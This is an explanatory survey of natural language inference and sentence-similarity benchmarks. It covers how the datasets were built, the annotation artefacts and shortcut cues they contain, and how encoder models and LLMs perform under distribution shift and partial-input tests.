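# How entailment and sentence-similarity models generalise beyond their training data

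## Entailment, similarity and the datasets that teach them

Natural language inference (NLI), also known as recognising textual entailment, is the task of judging one sentence, the hypothesis, against another, the premise, which is assumed to be true. The hypothesis may follow from the premise (entailment), be ruled out by it (contradiction) or be left open by it (neutral). Semantic textual similarity (STS) is the task of scoring how close two sentences are in meaning, usually from 0 to 5. Both are used in search, question answering, summarisation and the evaluation of machine translation. Researchers usually train models on large collections of labelled sentence pairs and test them on pairs held back from the same collection. Models often do as well as people on these in-distribution pairs, which come from the same source and procedure as the training data. They often do much worse on out-of-distribution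 (OOD) pairs, which come from a different source or procedure. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes this pattern for NLI and takes it as a sign that the models rely more on matching surface patterns than on reasoning.

A pair of sentences can be labelled a contradiction in NLI and still score high in STS. The captions "A girl in water, with goggles and swimming cap" and "A girl in water without goggles or a swimming cap" cannot both be true of the same girl at the same moment, so their NLI label is contradiction. But they differ only in what she wears, and *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017), the report on that year's STS competition, gives them an average human score of 3.0, above the middle of the scale. Four of five leading systems scored the pair between 4.0 and 4.8, close to full equivalence, and the fifth gave it 0.1. A high similarity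 score therefore does not establish entailment.

### What counts as entailment

In the strict logical definition, set out in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025), a study of inference over clinical-trial text, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world where the premise is true. The two contradict each other if no world makes both true, and they are neutral in all other cases. Linguists have a quick check for strict entailment called the cancellation test. In an example from *Quantum NLP models on Natural Language Inference* (2025), "Mary ate an apple" entails "Mary ate some fruit" because anyone who says the first and adds that Mary did not eat any fruit contradicts themselves.

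Most NLI datasets use a looser definition of entailment. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006) proposed in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* that a text entails a hypothesis if a person who reads the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* kept this definition and based it on common human understanding of language.

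Whether entailment means strict logical consequence or probable truth affects how pairs are labelled. In one widely used dataset, all five annotators chose entailment for the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport". But the males could be boys, so under strict logic the pair is neutral. Both definitions are still used in prompts for large language models (LLMs). The prompt in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) defines an entailed hypothesis as "most likely true given the premise", while the one in *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) asks whether the hypothesis "follows logically" from the premise. A model that followed both prompts could label the soccer pair differently under each.

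Neutral is the most mixed of the three labels. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) points out that it groups together pairs on unrelated themes, pairs where the hypothesis is more specific than the premise, and pairs where ordinary usage rather than literal meaning blocks the inference. Two teams can agree on what entailment is and still disagree about which pairs are neutral.

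Entailment also has a direction. "A person in an orange shirt reaching up" entails "A person is reaching up", but the reverse doesn't hold, because the shorter sentence doesn't mention a shirt. In the set notation of *Focus On Facts* (2026), T₁ entails T₂ when F(T₂) ⊆ F(T₁), where F(T) is the set of facts that a text T expresses. Similarity has no direction, and neither does paraphrase identification, the yes-or-no task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

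### Entailment pairs written to order

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) because the existing hand-labelled sets, with fewer than a thousand examples each, were too small to train neural networks. SNLI has 570,152 sentence pairs: 550,152 for training, 10,000 for development (tuning a model's settings) and 10,000 for testing. Nearly all the premises are captions from Flickr30k, which has about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photographs.

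About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses. A worker saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo itself, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". Each new caption took the label of the request it answered. This keeps the three labels equal in number but also leaves annotation artefacts, which are patterns in the wording that reveal the label.

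SNLI used photographed scenes to resolve ambiguity about whether two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if they describe one event, and are neutral if they describe two. Bowman and colleagues saw a problem with each reading. If annotators never assume a shared event, only broad statements can contradict each other. If they always assume one, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts a sentence about someone eating a sandwich for lunch. Asking workers to describe a single scene made the shared event a natural assumption, so a model trained on SNLI learns to identify contradictions under that assumption.

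For about 57,000 pairs, four workers besides the writer chose a label, and the gold label was the one that at least three of the five people picked. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs, and no label got three votes on 2%. This check covered every development and test pair, but more than nine in ten training pairs have only their writer's label.

Captions describe visible scenes, so they rarely mention time, belief or possibility. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) applied the same method to a wider range of texts. Their Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI) has about 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres. Its 387 workers wrote sentences that were definitely, possibly or definitely not correct about a "situation or event" instead of a photo. The 392,702 training pairs cover five genres: fiction,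 government documents, articles from the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides. Five others appear only in the development and test sets: the 9/11 Commission report, face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, non-fiction from Oxford University Press and short pieces about language from the periodical *Verbatim*. Researchers therefore report two MNLI scores, "matched" for the genres in training and "mismatched" for the rest. Premises average 22.3 words, compared with 14.1 in SNLI.

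### Pairs scored for similarity

The standard similarity dataset, the STS Benchmark, draws on more varied sources. An STS competition had run every year since 2012, each time with new sentence pairs from sources such as headlines, video descriptions and forum posts. For 2017 the organisers took sentences from SNLI but paired them anew by word-vector similarity, so that the original entailment labels could not leak into the scores. Five crowd workers scored each English pair, and the gold score is the average of their ratings. Cer and colleagues then built the benchmark from 8,628 English pairs from the 2012–2017 rounds, with 5,749 for training, 1,500 for development and 1,379 for testing. Of these pairs, 4,299 come from news, 3,250 from captions and 1,079 from forums. There is a small shift within the forum pairs, because the training, development and test portions each come from a different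 forum collection.

Annotators worked from this scale:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The sentences mean the same thing | "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" / "The bird is bathing in the sink" |
| 4 | Mostly equivalent; unimportant details differ | "Two boys are playing a video game" / "Two boys on a couch are playing video games" |
| 3 | Roughly equivalent; important information differs or is missing | "He is not a suspect anymore," John said / "John said he is considered a witness but not a suspect" |
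| 2 | Not equivalent, with some details in common | "They flew into the nest together" / "They flew out of the nest in groups" |
| 1 | Not equivalent, but on the same topic | "The young lady enjoys listening to the guitar" / "The woman is playing the violin" |
| 0 | No overlap in meaning | "A race car driver is driving his car through the mud" / "The black dog is running through the snow" |

Among the common datasets, only SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) has both kinds of judgement on the same pairs. Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014) introduced it in *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*. It contains about 10,000 English pairs, each with an entailment label and a relatedness rating on a five-point scale. They simplified photo and video captions, then applied rewriting rules, such as adding a negation, to produce variants that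 they could pair up. They left out named entities and idioms to isolate how word meanings combine. Bowman and colleagues observe that the partly automatic construction introduced spurious patterns. Relatedness is also broader than similarity. Cer and colleagues give "night" and "day" as words that are closely related but not very similar.

In 2017 the question-and-answer website Quora released Quora Question Pairs, a set of about 404,000 pairs of its users' questions, each labelled yes or no for whether the two ask the same thing. About 37% are labelled yes. That share is a poor guide to how common duplicates are on the site, because Quora's first sample contained too many duplicates and the company added non-duplicates, partly from pairs that it already listed as related questions. The set is part of GLUE, a suite of nine language tasks. *Advances and Challenges in Semantic Textual Similarity*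 (Kumar, Upadhye and Piedy, 2026) lists GLUE among the main benchmarks for similarity research.

### From a pretrained model to a label or a score

Nearly all current systems begin with pretraining, in which a neural network learns from large amounts of unlabelled text. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned to fill in words hidden from a passage, while GPT-style models learn to predict the next word. Fine-tuning then trains the network further on labelled examples of one task, such as the SNLI pairs. BERT and its relatives are called encoder models because they turn text into vectors (lists of numbers). GPT-style models, or autoregressive LLMs, generate text and can also do a task from a prompt without fine-tuning.

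There are two common ways of applying an encoder to a pair. A cross-encoder takes both sentences as one input, so that every word of the premise can influence how the network represents every word of the hypothesis. For NLI, a final layer turns the result into three numbers z₁, z₂ and z₃, one for each label, and the softmax function turns those into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

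If the final layer produces 2, 1 and 0 for entailment, neutral and contradiction, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the model outputs entailment. Fine-tuning adjusts the network to raise the probability of the correct label. For STS, the final layer produces one number instead of three.

A bi-encoder processes each sentence separately and produces one vector for each, known as a sentence embedding. The usual score for a pair with embeddings u and v is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

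cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show how cosine similarity is calculated. If u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, both vectors have length 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. If v is instead (−4, 3), the dot product and cosine are both 0. Doubling the length of either vector doesn't change the cosine.

Bi-encoders are popular because they need little computation. To compare every pair among 10,000 sentences, a cross-encoder must process nearly 50 million pairs, whereas a bi-encoder processes each sentence once and compares the resulting vectors with simple arithmetic. However, because a bi-encoder processes sentences separately, no word in one sentence can affect the representation of the other. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so by itself it cannot show which sentence entails the other.

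Improving an embedding model for one purpose can make it worse at separating the NLI labels. *Focus On Facts* describes a model trained to keep the facts of a text and ignore its style. On SNLI test pairs, its average cosine similarity was 0.89 for entailment, 0.86 for neutral and 0.80 for contradiction. The base model's averages were further apart, at 0.52, 0.43 and 0.30.

### Entailment labels as training data for similarity

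NLI pairs are plentiful and STS pairs are few, so researchers began training bi-encoders on NLI to produce sentence embeddings. InferSent, an early example, was a recurrent network trained on SNLI. In the comparison by Cer and colleagues, it reached a correlation of 0.76 with human scores on the STS Benchmark test set, while plain averages of word vectors reached between 0.41 and 0.57. Sent2Vec, which learned from raw text without any NLI labels, also reached 0.76, so entailment labels were not necessary for that score. The test also partly resembled InferSent's training data, since much of the benchmark consists of captions and 125 of its test pairs reuse SNLI sentences.

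Sentence-BERT, which Reimers and Gurevych introduced in 2019, applied the idea to BERT. During training on SNLI and MNLI, a bi-encoder produces u and v, and a softmax classifier predicts the NLI label from u, v and the element-by-element difference |u − v|. After training, users discard the classifier and compare embeddings by cosine. The supervised version of SimCSE, by Gao, Yao and Chen in 2021, drops the classifier altogether and works on the cosines directly. It takes a premise p, the hypothesis e that a worker wrote as entailed and the hypothesis c that a worker wrote as contradictory, and minimises

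−log [ exp(cos(p, e)/τ) / Σⱼ ( exp(cos(p, eⱼ)/τ) + exp(cos(p, cⱼ)/τ) ) ]

where j runs over all the examples in a training batch and τ is a small constant that sharpens the differences. The effect is to pull the premise towards its entailed hypothesis and push it away from its contradiction and from the other sentences in the batch. Neutral hypotheses play no part.

This recipe treats entailment as closeness, but that is only partly right. "There are animals outdoors" follows from the caption about two dogs in a field but leaves out most of its content. The recipe also treats contradiction as distance, although human raters gave the sentences about a swimmer with goggles and a swimmer without them a 3.0. Because the training sentences come from SNLI and MNLI, similarity models can also learn any habits of the workers who wrote them, even if the models never output an NLI label.

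### Accuracy and rank correlation

NLI researchers mostly report accuracy, the percentage of pairs that get the gold label. Accuracy should be compared with a baseline, such as the score of a program that always outputs the most common label. That program gets 34.3% on the SNLI test set, but 66% if neutral and contradiction are merged into one label. On Quora Question Pairs, it gets about 63% by always answering that the two questions are not duplicates.

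For similarity the usual measure is a correlation between model scores and human scores. The STS competitions used Pearson correlation, which is highest when the two sets of scores lie on a straight line. Most later work on embeddings prefers Spearman correlation, which looks only at the order. One ranks the pairs by human score and again by model score, takes the difference d between the two ranks of each pair, and, if there are no ties among n pairs, computes

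ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose people score four sentence pairs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a model gives them cosines of 0.95, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.20. The model swaps the middle two, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The correlation can be 1 even if every cosine falls between 0.80 and 0.89, which matters to anyone who wants to accept or reject pairs at a fixed cut-off.

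### Kinds of shift

"Out of distribution" covers several kinds of change, which may affect a model differently. The mildest is a new topic or genre with the same collection procedure, as in MNLI's mismatched set. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM, a strong neural model of the time, on MNLI and measured 72.3% accuracy on genres seen in training and 72.1% on five unseen genres. The same model scored 60.7% on SNLI, compared with 86.7% for a copy trained on SNLI. SNLI adds another new genre, captions, but it was also collected with different workers, different instructions and the assumption that both sentences describe the same photograph. These results don't show how much each difference contributed to the 26-point gap.

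The balance of labels can also change between datasets. SNLI's writers produced the three labels in equal numbers, while 29% of the pairs in SICK are entailments. A model trained on data where one pair in three is an entailment may make more errors where entailments are rarer or more common. Researchers can also change a few words in a pair so that the correct answer changes. Reordering words can have this effect. People gave "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog" and "A dog is carrying a man in a canoe" a similarity score of 1.8, but the five leading systems of 2017 gave the pair scores between 3.2 and 5.0.

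Datasets for a new language are usually translated from existing ones. *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) brought NLI to Burmese, and *Learning Cross-Lingual Sentence Representations via a Multi-task Dual-Encoder Model* (2018) used Google's translation system to translate the STS Benchmark into French, Spanish, German and Chinese. The organisers of the 2017 competition gave translated pairs the scores of the English originals, so people had judged wording that the model never received. Kumar and colleagues add that similarity benchmarks contain little dialect, mixed-language text or material in minority languages, which leaves these shifts largely unmeasured. Text length can also change between training and use. A model fine-tuned on 14-word captions may have to judge a claim against a whole article.

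It is harder to say what is out of distribution for LLMs, because the developer may be the only one who knows what was in the pretraining text. *NLI under the Microscope* notes that some models' pretraining data may have included SNLI by accident. It also notes that the construction in "the thing the person is eating is a sandwich" is very rare in SNLI. Such a sentence may therefore be out of distribution both for encoders trained on SNLI and for LLMs that saw it in pretraining.

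### Why a drop in score is hard to read

A model's score can fall on new data for two reasons other than a failure to generalise. First, the new test may be harder. ESIM scored 86.7% when trained and tested on SNLI, but 72% when trained and tested on MNLI. Noisier labels do not explain the difference, since individual annotators matched the gold label about 89% of the time in both datasets. An SNLI-trained ESIM that scored 72% on MNLI would therefore have dropped almost 15 points and still matched one trained on MNLI. Second, the label convention may have changed. A model trained on SNLI that calls the two sinking boats a contradiction has applied its training correctly, but it will be marked wrong on any test set whose annotators assumed two separate boats.

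All three causes can affect a single result. ECNU, the best system overall in the 2017 STS competition, had a correlation of 0.81 with human scores on Spanish-English pairs built from captions, but 0.34 on those from machine translation. The system itself may well account for some of the drop. It first translated the Spanish into English, and Cer and colleagues suspect that retranslating machine output hid the errors that mattered. But the test was also harder. The sentences were about twice as long, and 53% of the pairs had the top score of 5, which left little variation for a correlation to measure. The labelling differed too, with scores from a single expert instead of an average over five crowd workers. The two correlations alone do not show how much each cause contributed. Comparing a model trained on that kind of data with one that was not, using the same test pairs, controls for the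 test's difficulty. It does not show whether the second model misjudged the sentences or learned a different meaning for the labels.

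## Tests that hide part of the input

The label of an NLI pair describes how two sentences relate, so one sentence alone should not be enough to predict it. Researchers check this by training and testing a classifier on the hypotheses without their premises. If this hypothesis-only model beats the majority baseline (always predicting the most common label), the hypotheses alone contain information about the labels.

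Two teams published large versions of this test in 2018. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used fastText, a simple classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. It correctly labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set, nearly double the majority baseline. On MNLI, where the baseline is about 35%, it reached 53.9% on the matched genres and 52.3% on the mismatched ones, which it had never seen. The small drop suggests that most of the cues come from the writing task and not from the topics.

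In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a stronger classifier on ten datasets, using the same recurrent network as InferSent. The table gives its accuracy on each test set, except for MNLI, which uses the matched development set.

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses come from | Hypothesis-only (%) | Majority baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
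| SNLI | Crowd workers wrote one for each label | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MNLI | Crowd workers wrote one for each label | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | Templates about a participant in an event, such as whether it was aware | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers turned into statements | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | Automatic generation, with human ratings of likelihood | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| FN+ | The premise with one word swapped for a possible paraphrase | 61.1 | 57.5 |
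| DPR | The premise with a pronoun replaced by a noun it might refer to | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| ADD-1 | The premise with an adjective added or removed | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | Captions rewritten by rule | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | Simplified captions, judged against four other captions | 42.4 | 42.4 |

The hypothesis-only classifier beat the baseline on six of the ten datasets. The gap was widest on SNLI, where workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label, but hypotheses in datasets built in other ways also contained clues to the label. On SPR, the classifier beat the 80.6% scored by the best published system that read both sentences.

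The six results have more than one cause. In FN+, swapping in a wrong paraphrase often produced an ungrammatical sentence, such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues read 200 of the hypotheses and found that 88% of those the model correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed. In SPR, the model could draw on ordinary facts about the world. It correctly labelled the claim that experts were sentient in some event as entailed, and the same claim about a campaign as not entailed. Bad grammar is an annotation artefact, but knowing that campaigns are not sentient is part of understanding language. A score above the baseline shows that the hypotheses contain information about the labels, but identifying the kind of information takes further analysis.

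A score at the baseline is weaker evidence. Every DPR hypothesis repeats its premise with the pronoun filled in, so Poliak and colleagues expected a hypothesis-only model to do particularly well on the dataset. Most people could reject one of these hypotheses, "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves", without seeing the premise. Yet the model did no better than the baseline, though with only 3,400 pairs it may have had too little to learn from. A hypothesis-only model also failed to beat the baseline on SICK, although Gururangan and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Lai and Hockenmaier that negation and word overlap strongly predict its labels. No hypothesis-only model can detect word overlap, because that requires seeing both sentences. *Misleading Failures of Partial-Input Baselines*, a 2019 paper by Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, warns against treating a partial-input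 model's failure as proof that a dataset is clean.

### Words that give the label away

To find the cues in SNLI and MNLI, Gururangan and colleagues measured how strongly each word goes with each label. Their measure was pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word w and a label l occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent:

PMI(w, l) = ln [ p(w, l) / ( p(w) p(l) ) ]

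PMI is the logarithm of a ratio: the share of a word's uses that fall under a label, p(w, l)/p(w), divided by the label's overall share, p(l). With three balanced labels, a word that has half its uses under one label scores ln(0.5/0.333), or about 0.41, for that label. A word spread evenly over the labels scores 0, and a word that occurs under only one label scores ln 3, or about 1.10.

Rare words distort this measure. A word that occurs three times, always in contradictions, would get the maximum score even if that pattern were chance. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before calculating. The rare word's counts become 103, 100 and 100, and its PMI falls to about 0.02. A word that occurs 3,000 times, always in contradictions, still scores about 1.04.

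The highest-scoring words show how the workers wrote their hypotheses. For entailments they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "animal" for a dog, "instrument" for a guitar and "outdoors" for a beach, and exact numbers with "some" or "at least". For neutral hypotheses they added plausible details that the premise left open, including adjectives ("tall", "sad", "popular"), superlatives ("first", "favorite") and reasons introduced by "because". For contradictions they used negation ("nobody", "no", "never", "nothing") or an activity that rules out most others, such as "sleeping". They also used "cat" to contradict captions of the many photographs of dogs. In the SNLI hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues counted, "sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions, and "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction.

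Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged some of these habits. In SNLI's instructions, the example of an entailment contained "animals" and "outdoors", two of the strongest entailment cues, and the neutral example added a purpose, "to catch a stick".

Length is also a cue. Half of all SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens (words and punctuation marks) are neutral, because added details make a sentence longer. Entailed hypotheses tend to be short, and 8.8% of them use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Workers apparently wrote many entailments by deleting part of the caption. Even the words most strongly associated with a label are fairly rare, so removing a short list of them from the dataset would leave most of the cues in place.

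### The hard subset

A dataset can contain cues that a model trained on it doesn't use. To look for signs that models do use them, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set in two. They called the pairs that fastText labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone "easy" and the rest "hard". They then tested three leading models that read both sentences. The best of them, DIIN, scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Its corresponding scores on MNLI's matched genres were 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%. The other two models, including ESIM, showed similar gaps.

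Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on artefacts and that the field had overestimated their ability. The gaps fit that conclusion but also limit it. By construction, fastText scores 0% on the hard subset, so a model that used only the same cues would score close to zero there. DIIN's 72.7% must come from the premise or from cues that fastText missed. Easy pairs may also be easier for legitimate reasons. An animal outdoors does follow from a dog in a field, and a model that makes this inference properly gets the same score as one that has learned to associate "outdoors" with entailment. Mislabelled pairs may also contribute to the gaps, since a wrong label is less likely to match the cues and the pair is therefore more likely to fall in the hard subset. Srikanth and Rudinger distinguished what a model could do from what it does in the title of a 2022 paper, *Partial-Input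 Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't*.

The hard subset has artefacts too. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it becomes a cue against contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues also warn that deleting easy pairs would remove many valid inferences. They suggest balancing the cues across the labels instead.

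### Hypotheses written by language models

Having an LLM write the hypotheses might avoid the cues that crowd workers leave when they write quickly to a formula. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. Each model wrote new hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's training premises, producing 133,629 training pairs per model. They checked 300 pairs from each set by hand and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, 90% of Llama's and 84% of Mistral's, compared with 93% for the original SNLI. They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

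Labels were easier to predict from the hypothesis alone in the LLM-generated data than in the crowd workers' data. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses reached 96% on GPT-4's data, 91% on Llama's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on the original SNLI pairs. GPT-4's labels were the most predictable of the four sets and also the most accurate.

Repetition explains much of this. For the premise "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", a human worker's contradiction placed the women in a living room, while GPT-4's had them swimming in a pool. "Swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of them, and "sitting on a bench" appears more than 10,000 times in Mistral's data. Several other cues came from the examples in the prompt. Llama used "Someone", the first word of the prompt's neutral example, 4,092 times, always in a neutral hypothesis.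 *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), a longer account of the same study, reports that a classifier limited to the ten most informative words exceeded 60% on each LLM's data but barely beat the baseline on SNLI.

The LLMs also repeated the workers' habits. A BERT model trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4, higher than on SNLI's own. All these figures are for unfiltered output that models released in 2023 produced from a single prompt. Newer models, more varied prompts or a filtering step might reduce the cues, but a generated dataset can have accurate labels and still contain them.

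### Statements the model has seen before

An LLM may also ignore the premise and call a hypothesis entailed because its pretraining text stated the hypothesis as a fact. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) named this tendency attestation bias in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. They tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on Levy/Holt, a dataset of sentence pairs that mention the same two things and differ only in the verb phrase. Because they couldn't search the pretraining text, they asked each model separately whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown, and counted it as attested if the model answered "true".

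They then replaced each premise with a random statement about the same things. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" supports the hypothesis that he is a politician from Texas, but the replacement, "George Bush resided in Texas", does not. "Entailment" was therefore the wrong answer for nearly all the new pairs, though a manual check found that about 10% were still entailments by chance. LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were respectively 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis was attested as when it was not.

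McKenna and colleagues divided the original pairs by whether the bias pointed to the correct label. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", so a model that only recalls the second statement gets the answer right. In the reverse direction there is no entailment, and a model that relies on memory in the same way gets the answer wrong. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where the bias helped and 10.8 where it hurt. LLaMA's scores were 65.5 and 8.1, and PaLM's were 79.1 and 31.5. PaLM's drop was much smaller on RTE-1, the first of the PASCAL entailment sets, where it went from 87.1 to 83.4.

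Names appear to trigger the recall. Replacing the names in Levy/Holt with other common names of the same type didn't change the logic of each pair, but GPT-3.5 recognised only 55% of the entailments, down from 92%. Telling the models to ignore what they had memorised made little difference. Placeholders such as "location X" and "food Y" narrowed the gap between cases where recall helps and cases where it harms, although GPT-3.5 still scored 67.1 on the first and 18.8 on the second.

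*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) tries to use attestation bias instead of removing it. If a premise is true and entails the hypothesis, the hypothesis must also be true, so recalling whether it is true becomes a useful guide to entailment. The method therefore gives the model only attested premises. On Levy/Holt, it improved the overall performance of two LLMs and reduced the harm from the bias. However, a true hypothesis need not follow from a true premise, so the method makes recall a more reliable guide but does not replace it with inference.

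McKenna and colleagues found a second bias, towards answering "entailment" when the verb phrase in the hypothesis is more common in ordinary text than the one in the premise. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, tested newer models from the Llama-3, Mistral and DeepSeek families for this bias. All of them did worse on Levy/Holt pairs where the bias favoured the wrong label. Llama-3-70B, for example, had an area under the curve of 84.3 on the pairs where it favoured the right label and 70.6 on the others.

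Fine-tuning widened the gap. Cheng and colleagues trained the models on pairs that were logically valid but contrary to fact, so that remembered facts could not help. In these pairs, however, the verbs in entailed hypotheses were on average nearly six times as common as those in their premises. After training, Mistral-7B's score rose from 65.3 to 83.6 where frequency helped, but only from 57.2 to 58.8 where it hurt. General words tend to be more common than specific ones, and "X whispers to Y" does entail "X talks to Y", so frequency carries some information about entailment. A model that learns the frequency pattern will therefore improve on most NLI tests without learning to check which sentence entails the other.

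### Removing words from both sentences

Researchers can also delete some of the words in both sentences instead of hiding the whole premise. Removing the nouns turns the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" into "Two are running through a", and "The pets are sitting on a couch" into "The are sitting on a". A reader could guess from the verbs that these two sentences contradict each other, but many pairs become impossible to judge. In *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021), Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues removed whole classes of words from MNLI. A BERT model fine-tuned on normal pairs scored 83.7% on normal test pairs and 69.8% on test pairs without nouns. It scored 73.4% on the latter when the nouns were removed from its training pairs too.

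Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, reproduced these results to within about half a point and extended the test to eight LLMs. To compare systems that start from different accuracies, they calculated how much of a system's above-chance performance survives:

R = 100 × (s_changed − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is the score on normal pairs, s_changed is the score after the deletion, and c is chance, which is 33.3% for three labels. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, scored 87.8% on MNLI and 72.8% after the nouns were deleted. Its margin above chance fell from 54.5 points to 39.5, so R is 72%.

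Deleting words can also push an LLM towards one answer. When nouns were removed, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same label to at least 96% of MNLI pairs. Where a model's answer scores were available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each label's average score before picking the highest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% of its above-chance MNLI performance without this correction and 49% with it.

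With nouns removed from MNLI, every system that answered without generating reasoning first kept between 36% and 72% of its above-chance performance. On ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models, the same systems kept between 14% and 29%. Model size made little difference. Two versions of OLMo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, kept 68% and 70% on MNLI.

The only reasoning model in the study, Grok 4.7, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. It was also the only system that did better on normal ANLI pairs (77.9%) than on normal MNLI pairs (71.8%). Talman and Chatzikyriakidis urge caution because these are raw accuracies on 400 pairs per task. Results from one model cannot show whether reasoning in general removes the difference between the datasets.

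The same tests give a different result for similarity. RoBERTa's scores on the STS Benchmark correlated with human scores at 0.90 on normal pairs but at only 0.05 when one sentence was missing, so one sentence alone is almost no help in predicting the score. Shuffling the words of both sentences lowered the correlation only to 0.85, while removing the nouns lowered it to 0.56. A model can therefore do well on this benchmark while largely ignoring word order, even though word order determines who carries whom in the pair about the man, the dog and the canoe.

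### Shortcuts or memorised test items

An LLM may score highly on damaged MNLI pairs because the remaining words contain shortcuts, or because it saw the test pairs in pretraining and recognises them in damaged form. MNLI has been online for years, so memorisation is plausible. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first tested this explanation with OLMo, whose developers publish its pretraining data. They searched the pretraining data of an earlier version, OLMo 2, for exact 13-word sequences from the premises. They found matches for 21% of MNLI's premises and more than 70% of those in the first two rounds of ANLI. If having seen the text helped a model handle damaged pairs, its scores should have fallen less on ANLI than on MNLI.

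They also compared damaged pairs whose premises appeared in the data with pairs whose premises did not. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, and the differences went in both directions. About four would show one by chance if the comparisons were independent. But the search could not detect paraphrased or reformatted copies, and it provides little evidence about models with secret training data.

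The evidence for shortcuts on MNLI itself is mixed. Like Gururangan and colleagues, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a hypothesis-only classifier to divide the pairs into easy and hard. When they removed the nouns, OLMo 3 32B's score fell 7.5 points less on the easy pairs than on the hard ones. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes "not", "no" and "never", its score fell more on the easy pairs. Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller OLMo 3 showed the same reversal. But with the nouns removed, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy pairs, and Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference.

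To rule out memorisation, the researchers built 368 new pairs with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. For most premises, two LLMs outside the test group wrote hypotheses in two styles. One style followed MNLI's instructions and examples, and the other avoided known cues such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only those where the labels matched. This left 168 MNLI-style pairs, 148 pairs without the known cues and 52 pairs taken from successive versions of Wikipedia articles.

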